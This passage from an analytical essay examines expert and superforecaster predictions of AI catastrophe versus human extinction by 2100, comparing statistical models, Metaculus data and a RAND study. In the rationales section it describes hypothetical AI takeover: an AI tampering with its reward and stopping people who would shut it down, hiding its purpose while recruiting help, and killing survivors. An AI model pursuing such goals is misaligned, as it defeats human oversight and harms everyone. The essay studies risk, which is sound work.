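| 5th percentile | 0.0000012% | 0.00009% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.43% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 0.12% | 8.9% |
| 95th percentile | 0.59% | 37% |
| Highest forecast | 3.2% | 92% |

(The plain average of the forecasts for 2100 would be somewhat below 8.9%, because averaging yearly risks gives extra weight to the highest forecasts.)

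In yearly terms, the 95th percentile forecast for AI extinction is about 489,000 times the 5th. For nuclear extinction, the ratio is under 6,000. The group median is therefore a poorer guide to any one member's forecast for AI than for any other cause. People near the bottom of the range thought the chance of AI extinction was about one in a million, while people near the top thought it was more than one in three.

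A catastrophe forecast cannot exceed 100%, so anyone who put extinction at 37% must have had a personal ratio of at least 37%, provided the two answers were consistent. About eight people gave extinction forecasts that high. The person at 92% must have thought that an AI catastrophe would almost certainly be an extinction. At the other end, a forecaster who gave zero to extinction and anything above zero to catastrophe had a personal ratio of zero. The participants' own ratios thus probably ran from zero to above 90%, but it is unclear how many people were at each level.

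### How the choice of average changes the ratio

The mean of Grilo's yearly figures is about nine times the median and 22 times the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers). Crowds elsewhere show the same pattern. In 2024 a user called lbiii asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. When 44 people had answered, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. Eight answers of 99% would account for nearly all of that mean.

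Such differences do not carry over directly to the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio, because switching from medians to means changes the catastrophe figure too. If the mean were nine times the median for both questions, the ratio would stay the same. But catastrophe forecasts are closer to 100%, so they have less room to rise. If switching to means multiplied a group's extinction figure by nine and its catastrophe figure by four, a ratio of 18% would rise to about 40% without any change in the individual forecasts.

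Groups A and B show how much the method can matter.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of medians | 25% | 25% |
| Median personal ratio | 50% | 5% |
| Ratio of means | 46% | 12% |
| Ratio of geometric means | 11% | 13% |

The ratio of means has a clear interpretation. Someone who considered every forecaster equally likely to be right would average their probabilities, and the ratio of means is that person's probability of extinction given catastrophe. Writing *c* for each catastrophe forecast and *r* for each personal ratio, it equals

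(*c*₁*r*₁ + *c*₂*r*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*r*ₙ) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

This is an average of the personal ratios, weighted by how likely each person thought a catastrophe was. In Group A, the forecaster who gave catastrophe a 20% chance has 87% of the weight. This weighting makes sense for a conditional probability, because an AI catastrophe would be evidence that the people who had expected one understood AI better, and their views on whether it would end in extinction would then deserve more attention.

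In the XPT, the ratio of means would probably be higher than the ratio of medians. People with very high extinction forecasts must have high personal ratios, and they would carry a lot of weight in the ratio of means. That ratio would be lower only if many others combined a high forecast for catastrophe with a negligible one for extinction.

If the same people answered both questions, the ratio of the two geometric means equals the geometric mean of their personal ratios. A researcher could therefore calculate a typical personal ratio without knowing which extinction and catastrophe forecasts came from the same person. Grilo's published averages cover only extinction, so the calculation would also need the geometric mean of the catastrophe forecasts.

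However, a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Grilo had to exclude the seven zeros. Anyone who gave zero to extinction and more than zero to catastrophe has a personal ratio of zero, the lowest possible, so leaving such people out makes the group's figure too high. Very small forecasts also have too much influence. If one of the remaining 156 people changed an answer from one in a million to one in 100 billion, the geometric mean would fall by 7%, though both answers mean "this will not happen". The median is resistant to such changes, which is a good reason to report a median for each question but does little to justify dividing one median by the other.

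### What pairing the answers would show

The direct solution is to divide each participant's extinction forecast by their own catastrophe forecast, but no published analysis appears to do this. The individual forecasts exist, since Grilo worked from them, so anyone who could match the two sets of answers by person could do the analysis easily.

The superforecasters' individual ratios would show whether the group's 18% describes many of them. These ratios might cluster around 18%, or they might split between one camp near zero, who thought some people would survive almost anything, and another above 50%, who thought a hostile AI would leave nobody alive. The median extinction and catastrophe forecasts are compatible with either pattern, but only the first would mean that superforecasters shared a view of how deadly AI catastrophes are.

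Pairing each participant's two answers would also show whether people who thought catastrophe more likely also thought it more likely to end in extinction. If they did, one belief, such as how powerful AI will become, may have driven both answers. Pairing would also show how many participants gave extinction a higher probability than catastrophe, which is inconsistent. Some errors of this kind are likely, since one participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

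The organisers could also have asked for the conditional probability directly. The main tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, but the follow-up survey had some. Respondents gave the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or something comparably transformative. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The AI experts' median was 6% with the assumption and 2% without it. The survey had no similar question about extinction given an AI catastrophe.

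A reader of Hadshar's post found the superforecasters' answers strange and wondered how they could expect AGI to take so long. The reader presumably did the same division. If the probability of extinction is 1% given AGI by 2070 but only 0.225% overall, the probability of AGI by 2070 can be at most 22.5%. This limit holds for one consistent person's forecasts, but it need not hold here because the two figures are group medians. The questions also did not match exactly, because the survey asked about human extinction from any cause, without the 5,000-person threshold.

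Forecasters on Metaculus directly estimated the chance that, if the human population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction will follow within 20 years. The combined forecast from 44 people was 22%. This figure is not comparable with the XPT's 18% or 25%, because the question covers every cause and starts from a loss of about 95% of humanity. But the forecasters were considering extinction given an earlier disaster, so their estimate doesn't have to be inferred by dividing one median by another.

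## What the two forecasts imply about the severity of AI disasters

A severity curve gives the probability that a disaster kills more than a given share of humanity. The curve can never rise as the share grows, because a disaster that kills more than half of humanity also kills more than a tenth. The XPT forecasts provide two points on each group's curve for AI disasters by 2100. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity and a 0.38% probability that it kills all but 5,000 people. The AI experts gave probabilities of 12% and 3%.

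The organisers didn't ask about outcomes between catastrophe and extinction, so estimating how likely the forecasters thought AI was to kill half of humanity requires an assumption about how the probability falls as the death toll rises. Without one, the two forecasts only place the probability between 0.38% and 2.13% for the superforecasters and between 3% and 12% for the experts. The forecasts are also group medians, so a curve drawn through them may not match any one forecaster's beliefs.

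### A power law

The simplest smooth curve is a power law, in which multiplying the number of deaths by some factor always reduces the probability in the same proportion. The probability of more than *D* deaths is

P(*D*) = *C* × *D*^(−*a*)

where *C* sets the overall level of risk and the exponent *a* sets how quickly the probability falls as deaths increase. A tenth of 8 billion people is 800 million, and everyone but 5,000 is almost exactly 8 billion, so *D* rises tenfold between the two thresholds. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast removes *C*:

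ratio = 10^(−*a*), so *a* = −log₁₀(ratio)

| By 2100 | Ratio | Exponent | Fall in probability when deaths double |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: AI experts | 25% | 0.60 | 34% |
| AI: superforecasters | 18% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Nuclear: nuclear experts | 6.9% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Nuclear: superforecasters | 1.9% | 1.7 | 70% |
| Natural pathogens: superforecasters | 0.2% | 2.7 | 85% |

A lower exponent means the worst disasters are more likely relative to smaller ones. On the superforecasters' curves, an AI disaster that kills more than 3.2 billion people is 60% as likely as one that kills more than 1.6 billion. For nuclear war, the figure is 30%.

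The exponent also affects the expected number of deaths. Under these power laws, the average AI catastrophe kills 41% of humanity and the average nuclear catastrophe kills 21%. Multiplying these averages by the superforecasters' probabilities of catastrophe gives an expected loss by 2100 of 0.88% of humanity from AI and 0.84% from nuclear weapons. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely, but AI's heavier tail offsets this. Extinction accounts for 43% of the expected deaths from AI and only 9% of those from nuclear weapons.

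A power law cannot hold for small disasters, however. If the curves for AI continued to lower death tolls with the same exponents, the probability would reach 100% at about 5 million deaths for the superforecasters and about 24 million for the experts. Hardly anyone who gave AI catastrophe a 2% chance can have thought that a disaster as deadly as a major war was certain, so the real curve must be flatter for smaller disasters.

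The power law also has a problem at the top of the range, because it has no upper limit. Taken literally, the superforecasters' curve gives a 0.23% chance that AI kills more than 16 billion people, twice as many as were alive in 2022. The fit makes sense only if every death toll larger than the world population is counted as extinction.

### Deaths in wars and pandemics

Historical death tolls are the reason to try a power law. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the mid-twentieth century that the death tolls of wars roughly follow one. Aaron Clauset later estimated an exponent of about 0.5 for wars between states since 1823. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found exponents below 1 for both wars and epidemics, and adjusted their models because a disaster's death toll cannot exceed the world's population.

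The exponents for AI are therefore close to the historical ones, while those for nuclear war and natural pathogens are much higher. If an exponent of 0.5 held up to extinction, a war or pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would have about a one in three chance of killing everyone. The superforecasters' ratios were 1.9% for nuclear war and 0.2% for natural pathogens, so they evidently did not believe that the historical pattern continues to extinction for either.

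Statisticians fit their curves to disasters that almost all fall below the XPT's threshold for catastrophe. Using those curves between that threshold and the one for extinction means extrapolating beyond the data, which is a good reason not to rely on them there. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1% to 5% of the world's population. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, was unsure whether anything in recorded history would meet the threshold for catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed perhaps a fifth of humanity, but over several decades.

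Causes of disaster also have their own limits at the highest death tolls. A natural pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it reached, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for this to happen. Epidemics after European colonisation killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but a tenth survived. For nuclear war, one set of climate models projects more than 2 billion deaths (a quarter of humanity) from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion (over three fifths) from one between Russia and the United States. Even if these contested models are right, the nuclear curve could stay fairly high up to several billion deaths and then drop steeply, unlike a power law.

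Extrapolating from wars and pandemics to AI may also mislead because a virus spreads less easily as it runs out of people to infect, and an army usually stops fighting when its enemy surrenders. An AI trying to kill everyone could keep going, and the survivors would be less and less able to resist. If it could kill 90% of humanity while armies and governments were still working, it might find the remaining 10% easier to defeat, though finding them might be no easier. The curve for AI could then be almost level beyond some point, however steeply the curves for wars and epidemics fall.

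This objection applies only if AI acts as an adversary. In some of the disasters the XPT teams described, such as an accidental release of a pathogen or a nuclear war started through overreliance on AI, nothing would pursue the survivors, and the limits on ordinary pandemics and wars would still apply. A single exponent for "AI disasters" averages over causes that probably have very different severity curves.

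### Two kinds of disaster

A mixture model separates these causes. Suppose AI disasters come in two kinds: limited disasters, which kill more than a tenth of humanity but always leave survivors, and total disasters, which kill everyone. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(limited) + P(total)

P(extinction) = P(total)

A limited disaster is then a catastrophe that doesn't cause extinction. Superforecasters put its probability at 1.75%, and experts put it at 9%. The extinction-to-catastrophe ratio is now the share of catastrophes that end in extinction, and it doesn't measure how deadly the limited ones are.

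The literature on AI risk gives this model some support. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three routes to a global catastrophe through AI: more powerful warfare, faster development of other dangerous technologies, and loss of control over an AI with superhuman abilities. He links loss of control most directly to extinction. The XPT rationales that Hadshar collected also include mechanisms that would leave almost nobody alive once they began. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals corroding, and another described one that converted all available matter into computing power. A forecaster with such outcomes in mind would have no reason to think that killing 99% of people was much more likely than killing all of them.

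If limited disasters instead follow the same power law as nuclear war, since some of them would be nuclear wars, a few would cause extinction, and total disasters would account for the rest of the extinction forecast. With the superforecasters' nuclear exponent of 1.7, their probability of a total disaster would be 0.35%, or 91% of their extinction forecast. With the nuclear experts' exponent of 1.2, the AI experts' probability of a total disaster would be 2.3%, or 78% of the AI experts' extinction forecast.

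### The chance of losing half of humanity

Under the power law, the probability that AI kills more than half of humanity by 2100 is 0.64% for the superforecasters (2.13% × 5^(−0.75)) and 4.6% for the experts (12% × 5^(−0.60)). The 5 is the ratio of half of humanity to a tenth. Under the mixture, if limited disasters never kill more than half of humanity, only total disasters count, and the probabilities are 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

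These estimates are all near the bottom of the possible range, but counting survivors instead of deaths can give a very different answer. A world with 80 million survivors and one with 5,000 have both lost at least 99% of their people, but the first has 16,000 times as many survivors. Going from 7.2 billion survivors to 5,000 takes slightly more than six tenfold cuts. If each cut is equally difficult, each must multiply the probability by about 0.76 to match the superforecasters' two medians, and by about 0.80 to match the experts'. Losing half of humanity is a small step on this scale, so its probability would stay close to that of a catastrophe.

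| Shape of the curve for AI by 2100 | More than half dead: superforecasters | More than half dead: experts | More than 95% dead: superforecasters | More than 95% dead: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, limited disasters never above 50% | 0.38% | 3% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Mixture, limited disasters like nuclear war | 0.46% | 3.8% | 0.38% | 3.0% |
| Power law in deaths | 0.64% | 4.6% | 0.39% | 3.1% |
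| Power law in survivors | 2.0% | 11.3% | 1.5% | 9.0% |
| Every catastrophe near-total | 2.13% | 12% | 2.13% | 12% |

In the last row, every AI catastrophe kills more than 95% of humanity but usually leaves more than 5,000 people. Most forecasters probably didn't believe anything this extreme, but it fits both medians exactly, as does every other row. The superforecasters' two answers are therefore compatible with any chance of losing half of humanity from 0.38% to 2.13%, a more than fivefold range. The experts' answers are compatible with a fourfold range.

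The choice also affects which preparations would be useful. If the first row is right, preparing for a world that has lost between a tenth and half of its people would cover every outcome short of extinction. Those preparations would be nearly useless if the last row is right, because any survivors would be few and scattered.

### Why the curve may change with the date

Both groups' ratios of extinction to catastrophe rise with the date, but the 2100 figures understate the rise because they include disasters before 2050. Subtracting each earlier median from the later one gives a rough ratio for each period alone.

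| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | To 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| AI: AI experts | 6% | 23% | 27% |
| Nuclear: superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The superforecasters' and AI experts' figures are close for the second half of the century, at 25% and 27%, but far apart for 2030 to 2050. These figures are based on differences between medians, so they are even less precise than the medians themselves. An extinction after 2050 could also follow a catastrophe that began earlier. The tiny 2030 figures remain unreliable.

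One interpretation is that early AI systems could cause a disaster, or help people cause one, without being able to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that helps terrorists build a bioweapon but is not a capable enough agent to do more. More powerful systems later in the century might be able to keep control of the world and kill the survivors. Under this interpretation, nearly all early disasters would be limited, and total disasters would become more common later.

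Some evidence from the tournament fits this. Hadshar quotes one team that argued for a low extinction forecast because a disaster of that size would probably require artificial general intelligence, not the AI of 2022. The experts also expected advanced AI sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, they thought an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test in 2045, and the superforecasters thought 2060. In that test, a machine must pass for a human in conversation. If forecasters associated extinction with AI of roughly that ability, the experts' ratio should rise before 2050 and the superforecasters' after it, as they do in the table.

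The nuclear forecasts make this interpretation less convincing. Between the last two periods, the superforecasters' nuclear ratio rises about fourfold and their AI ratio sixfold. An expectation that the threat will become able to pursue survivors probably does not explain the nuclear rise. Forecasters may have expected larger arsenals or more destructive weapons, or they may have been more willing to give a non-negligible extinction probability for a distant date. Whatever raised the nuclear ratio could also have raised the AI ratio, though it did not raise the ratio for non-anthropogenic events.

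A later deadline may also raise the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk, even if the technology is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. It gives a damaged population longer to fall below 5,000, and an AI longer to gain the ability to kill the survivors. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) distinguishes extinction immediately after an AI takeover from extinction at some later date, perhaps because the AI gains new information or a new capability. If a takeover in 2045 killed enough people at first and extinction followed in 2060, the outcome would count only as a catastrophe by 2050, but as both a catastrophe and an extinction by 2100.

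### Forecasts with other thresholds

Forecasts at two severity thresholds fit almost any curve, but a third can show whether the curve bends. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked people at a conference in Oxford to estimate the probability of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction from each of eight causes before 2100. A billion people were about 15% of the world population at the time, so the middle threshold is close to the XPT's 10%. The last two columns of the table below show the power-law exponent between each pair of thresholds.

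| Cause | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Exponent below 1 billion | Exponent above 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.36 | 2.4 |

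(The other two causes were nanotechnology accidents and nuclear terrorism.)

For every cause except AI, the curve is steeper above a billion deaths than below it. No single power law fits any of the eight curves, and for most of them, one fitted only to the top two points would greatly exaggerate the chance of smaller disasters. AI's curve hardly falls between a million deaths and a billion and is flat above that, whereas a power law with an exponent of 0.75 would keep falling. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that respondents thought superintelligent AI would probably either do comparatively little harm or kill everyone.

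That reading relies on the same two round medians of 5% that make the survey's ratio of 100% doubtful. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant them as zero. Blanks are most likely to mean zero on questions about extinction, so leaving them out may have raised the extinction medians the most and made the top of every curve too flat. The question also specified superintelligent AI, which excludes many of the AI-assisted wars and accidents that the XPT teams included.

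Hadshar lists Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 and 1.9% for one that kills more than 95%, which could still leave hundreds of millions of people alive. The second forecast is 48% of the first. With the superforecasters' exponent of 0.75, it would be only 19% of the first.

Metaculus forecasters may have expected AI disasters to be deadlier than the superforecasters did. But it may also be much easier to kill 95% of people than all but 5,000 of them, and a power law in deaths barely reflects this difference. If the Metaculus forecasters thought that 37% of AI disasters that killed 95% of humanity would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, their ratio for extinction would be 18%, the same as the superforecasters'. The two sets of forecasts therefore do not necessarily conflict.

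The high Metaculus figure for AI does not seem to come from a general tendency to expect the worst. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post by the creator of the questions, defines a catastrophe as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years, and near-extinction as such a fall that reaches 95% within 25 years. It gives weighted forecasts for September 2023 of 2.86% for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.06% for near-extinction by nuclear war. The second figure is about 2% of the first, close to the superforecasters' ratio for nuclear risk, even though the post's upper threshold was easier to reach.

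Later Metaculus forecasts for AI have to be calculated by multiplying the answers to three questions. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. In companion questions in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked whether a catastrophe would be due to AI, and whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. The median for the first question was 35% in late 2025, and the medians for the other two were 25% and 30% by June 2026. Multiplying gives 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.8% for an AI catastrophe, and 8.8% × 0.30 = 2.6% for near-extinction.

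| Metaculus forecasts for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Near-extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, weighted by track record | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
| September 2023, weighted by track record | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| About October 2024, medians | 11% | 7.5% | 68% |
| June 2026, medians | 8.8% | 2.6% | 30% |

The catastrophe figures from before and after 2024 are not comparable, because the earlier ones are weighted toward people with good forecasting records, who tended to give lower forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the site's estimate for AI catastrophe had reached 15% by the summer of 2023, more than double the weighted figure for that September.

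The median for the 95% question alone has also been unstable. It was 68% in about October 2024, when 226 people had answered, and 22% in Tamay's list of related questions the following August. By November 2025, when Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) had 309 forecasters, it had risen to 30%. The 83 people who joined between the first and last of these dates could have caused much of the fall even if nobody else had changed an answer. A median that fell from 68% to 22% in less than a year is a poor basis for choosing between curves.

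One commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quoted a half-joking Metaculus user who said the best strategy was to give extinction the lowest possible probability, since nobody would be around to care about the score if it happened. Another replied that the user would almost certainly be dead by 2100 anyway, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the imagined benefit. If some people follow this strategy, it lowers the extinction forecasts more than the catastrophe forecasts and makes AI disasters look more survivable than the forecasters believe.

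The most recent large expert study covers several levels of harm, but they are much too low to show how probability changes between the XPT's catastrophe and extinction thresholds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to consider 24 AI risks and, for each, divide their probabilities for the next five years among five levels of harm. The top level begins at a million deaths, or one person in 8,000. The XPT's catastrophe threshold is 800 times higher. For the risk that AI systems have dangerous capabilities, the experts put the probability of top-level harm at 21.5% on average if governments and companies took no further precautions.

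That figure covers more than the probability of a million deaths, because the same level includes financial losses above $100 billion and harms such as global democratic collapse. An expert could therefore have given a high probability while expecting hardly any deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equally serious, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up study has a more useful threshold, the death of 60% of humanity, but its answers come from a small group chosen because its members disagreed about AI.

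## Why forecasters expected survivors

Both groups' median forecasts for 2100 were much lower for extinction than for catastrophe, and the teams' written rationales give some of the reasons. Hadshar quotes nine teams and notes whether each passage came from the catastrophe or extinction question, so readers can sort the arguments by the forecast they affect. An argument that makes every AI disaster less likely lowers both forecasts but doesn't change the ratio of extinction to catastrophe. That ratio falls only if an argument makes extinction less likely once a catastrophe has begun. The rationales don't show how many people an argument convinced or how much it changed their forecasts.

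### Doubts that lower both forecasts

Forecasters raised doubts under both questions about whether advanced AI would arrive in time. Some thought AGI would need a scientific breakthrough, not just larger versions of the systems of 2022. Others pointed out that earlier predictions of AGI had failed. One team expected governments, protesters and criminals to slow AGI's development by attacking AI systems, for instance by corrupting their training data. If a forecaster halves the chance of AGI because of such doubts, the chance of any disaster that requires AGI also halves, whether or not anyone survives it.

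Lowering the chance of AGI reduces the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk only if some catastrophes don't require AGI. If simpler systems accounted for 0.6 percentage points of the superforecasters' 2.13% catastrophe forecast and none of their 0.38% extinction forecast, halving the chance of AGI would reduce the forecasts to about 1.4% and 0.19%. The ratio would fall only from 18% to 14%.

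Human control over AI also affects mainly whether a disaster starts, and has much less to do with how many people survive it. On both questions, one team argued that people would not let AI decide alone whether to use nuclear weapons. Members of other teams expected regulation, or a human who could always step in. Their opponents replied that armed forces would hand over more decisions to AI because they want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack.

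A few arguments are harder to classify. One team suggested that AI might help defenders as much as attackers by speeding up work on vaccines and antidotes, although these would still take time to produce. A vaccine that arrives too late to prevent a catastrophe may still prevent extinction.

### Deserts, islands and uncontacted peoples

The arguments about survivors appear almost entirely under the extinction question. Four of the quoted teams wrote there that killing nearly everyone would be very difficult. Only one made the same point about killing a tenth of humanity, reusing its own sentence with a different threshold. Six of the nine teams mentioned remote or isolated people when they discussed extinction. None of the quoted passages on catastrophe mentions them, and a disaster can kill 800 million people without reaching remote places such as the Sahara.

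If only one person in a million survived a disaster, 8,000 people would remain, which is above the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. One team put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the outside world, at about 10,000. If half of those tribespeople or one in 400 Saharans survived, the population would still be 5,000. Another team wrote that humanity could survive the worst imaginable bioweapon if a single tribe were fully isolated. That may be true, but the tournament would still count it as extinction if only a tribe of a few hundred survived.

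Several teams also doubted that an AI would have any reason to go after people in remote places. One compared them to raccoons, which an AI would not bother to exterminate because they pose little threat to it. An AI's rivals would be the people who could switch it off or compete with it, not villagers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Another team thought that even a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would be unlikely to search every small island for people to use as raw material. The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only by explicitly aiming for it.

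A more capable AI would find it easier to reach remote people, but even a very powerful one might leave them alive if it had no motive to kill them.

Forecasters also expected people to fight back. One team listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, and imagined them attacking a hostile AI while it was still trying to gain control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories. If they succeeded then, there might be no catastrophe, so this argument lowers both forecasts. It lowers the ratio of the extinction forecast to the catastrophe forecast only to the extent that people stop the AI after it has killed hundreds of millions.

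### Ways to reach everyone

One answer from forecasters who gave higher probabilities was that an AI might deliberately remove a threat. A team's AI expert argued that a system trained to maximise a reward could often tamper with the reward more easily than earn it. People who noticed would want to shut the system down or reprogram it, so it would have to stop them. This is a reason to expect a catastrophe, but it does little to answer the point about raccoons, because a tribe that has never heard of the AI cannot shut it down.

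Side effects better explain how an AI could kill everyone, because an AI that makes the planet uninhabitable doesn't need to find survivors or have a reason to look for them. Besides the removal of oxygen and the conversion of all matter into computers, one team suggested that an AI might cool the Earth, since computers work best at lower temperatures than people do. Another imagined rival AI systems fighting for control of the future and wiping out humanity as a by-product. Living somewhere remote wouldn't protect people from a change in the whole atmosphere. If forecasters had only disasters of this kind in mind, their ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk should have been close to 100%.

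One team questioned why an AI would confine itself to the Earth's resources when space has far more. If it left early enough, it might never damage the Earth, which would lower the forecasts for both catastrophe and extinction. But if it stripped the Earth for materials first, the resources in space would not save anyone.

The remaining answer was that AGI could invent technologies nobody has yet thought of. This should raise the extinction forecast more than the catastrophe forecast, because known weapons might already be enough to kill a tenth of humanity, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. One team doubted that an AI could produce even the inventions people have already thought of. It pointed out that after designing a deadly protein or pathogen, an AI would still need laboratory experiments, manufacturing and a way to deploy the result. The team thought these steps might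 be difficult enough to prevent even an attack that killed a tenth of humanity.

### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the research institute RAND, later examined the practical difficulties. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove their hypothesis, considering only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Their standard for extinction was stricter than the tournament's because it required the death of every human.

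The team expected a nuclear attack by AI to be a catastrophe with survivors who might rebuild, even if the AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. There would be too few warheads to hit everyone directly or irradiate all usable farmland, and fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team also considered the weapons fairly safe from AI for now. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the report concluded that existing safeguards would prevent AI from causing their use. That could change if governments brought AI into launch decisions or an AI gained unauthorised access.

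A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* considered it possible, though unlikely, that nuclear war and the famine that could follow would cause human extinction within 75 years, according to UA.NEWS's *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. The other possible cause it named was the malicious use of AI, particularly to make biological weapons.

RAND took pathogens more seriously too. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, but the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle to extinction was reaching communities that would isolate themselves once they saw the pandemic spreading. An AI would have to pursue them after most of the people who maintained its power stations and data centres had died. The team could not decide whether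 this was a likely route to extinction, and did not rule it out.

Gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced in a year, could leave no habitable place on Earth. Industry can already make these gases, which last for hundreds or thousands of years. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls this a true extinction threat but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

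The team concluded that for any of these methods to work, an AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running without human maintenance. An AI could also combine methods. A pathogen would not have to kill more than 99% of people if the AI then launched nuclear weapons at the places where survivors had gathered.

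RAND gave no probabilities, but its findings imply different ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk for the three methods. The ratio would be close to zero for nuclear weapons, low for pathogens unless something hunted down the survivors, and possibly close to 100% for a large enough release of greenhouse gases. The superforecasters' ratios of about 2% for nuclear weapons and 1% for engineered pathogens fit this well. Their 18% for AI makes sense if they gave some weight to an AI that would kill the survivors of a war or plague.

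Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which agrees with the XPT team that thought AI would have to aim explicitly at extinction. But his team examined three familiar threats, none of which resembles an AI that remakes the planet for its own purposes. The study therefore supports the forecasters who thought that killing everyone on purpose would be hard, but it does little to address the argument that AI could cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

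### Three explanations for a disaster with survivors

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compared the XPT with Metaculus and inferred that XPT participants saw a higher chance of AI killing many people but not everyone. From the tournament's answers, he estimated that participants saw roughly an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. He guessed that they would put the chance of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, at about 50% if AGI arrived. These doubts seemed to him enough to explain why they thought an AI catastrophe less likely than Metaculus users did, but not why their extinction forecast was also lower.

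The comparison with Metaculus is shaky because its upper threshold was only a 95% fall in population. Doubts about superintelligence could also lower the ratio without any special belief about survivors, if less capable systems could kill a tenth of humanity but not everyone. But the conclusion doesn't depend on Metaculus, since the superforecasters' own two medians leave about 1.75 percentage points for a catastrophe with survivors.

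Alexander offered three explanations of how such a disaster might happen, and they fit the tournament's questions unequally well.

In the first, humans fight a war against AI and win. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of humanity in six years. To count as a catastrophe, a war against AI would have to kill more than three times that share in less time, and humans would still have to defeat an opponent capable of killing so many. That could happen, especially if the war turned nuclear, but many of the wars humans might win would kill too few people to count under either question.

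The second possibility is that AI helps to cause a disaster but isn't enough of an agent to kill the survivors, as in his example of the terrorists' bioweapon. This possibility matches the rationales best. The team that included narrow AI in its forecast worried about the use of such AI in war, biology, and critical systems such as energy and food. Similar concerns persisted in 2026, when the Los Angeles Times reported that many AI researchers worried more about people using AI to wipe out their adversaries than about AI deciding to end humanity.

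The superforecasters' other answers limit how much of the gap bioweapons can explain. Even if AI caused every engineered pandemic in their 0.8% catastrophe forecast and none ended in extinction, that would account for less than half of the 1.75-point gap. Nuclear war could account for the rest if AI caused about a quarter of the nuclear catastrophes in their 4% forecast. This rough check suggests that AI-assisted disasters could explain the gap only if superforecasters attributed a large share of the century's worst wars and pandemics to AI.

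Alexander's last explanation is that AI defeats humanity but lets people go on living in some form. This would count as a catastrophe without extinction only if the AI killed at least 800 million people while taking power and then stopped killing.

### If an AI takes control first

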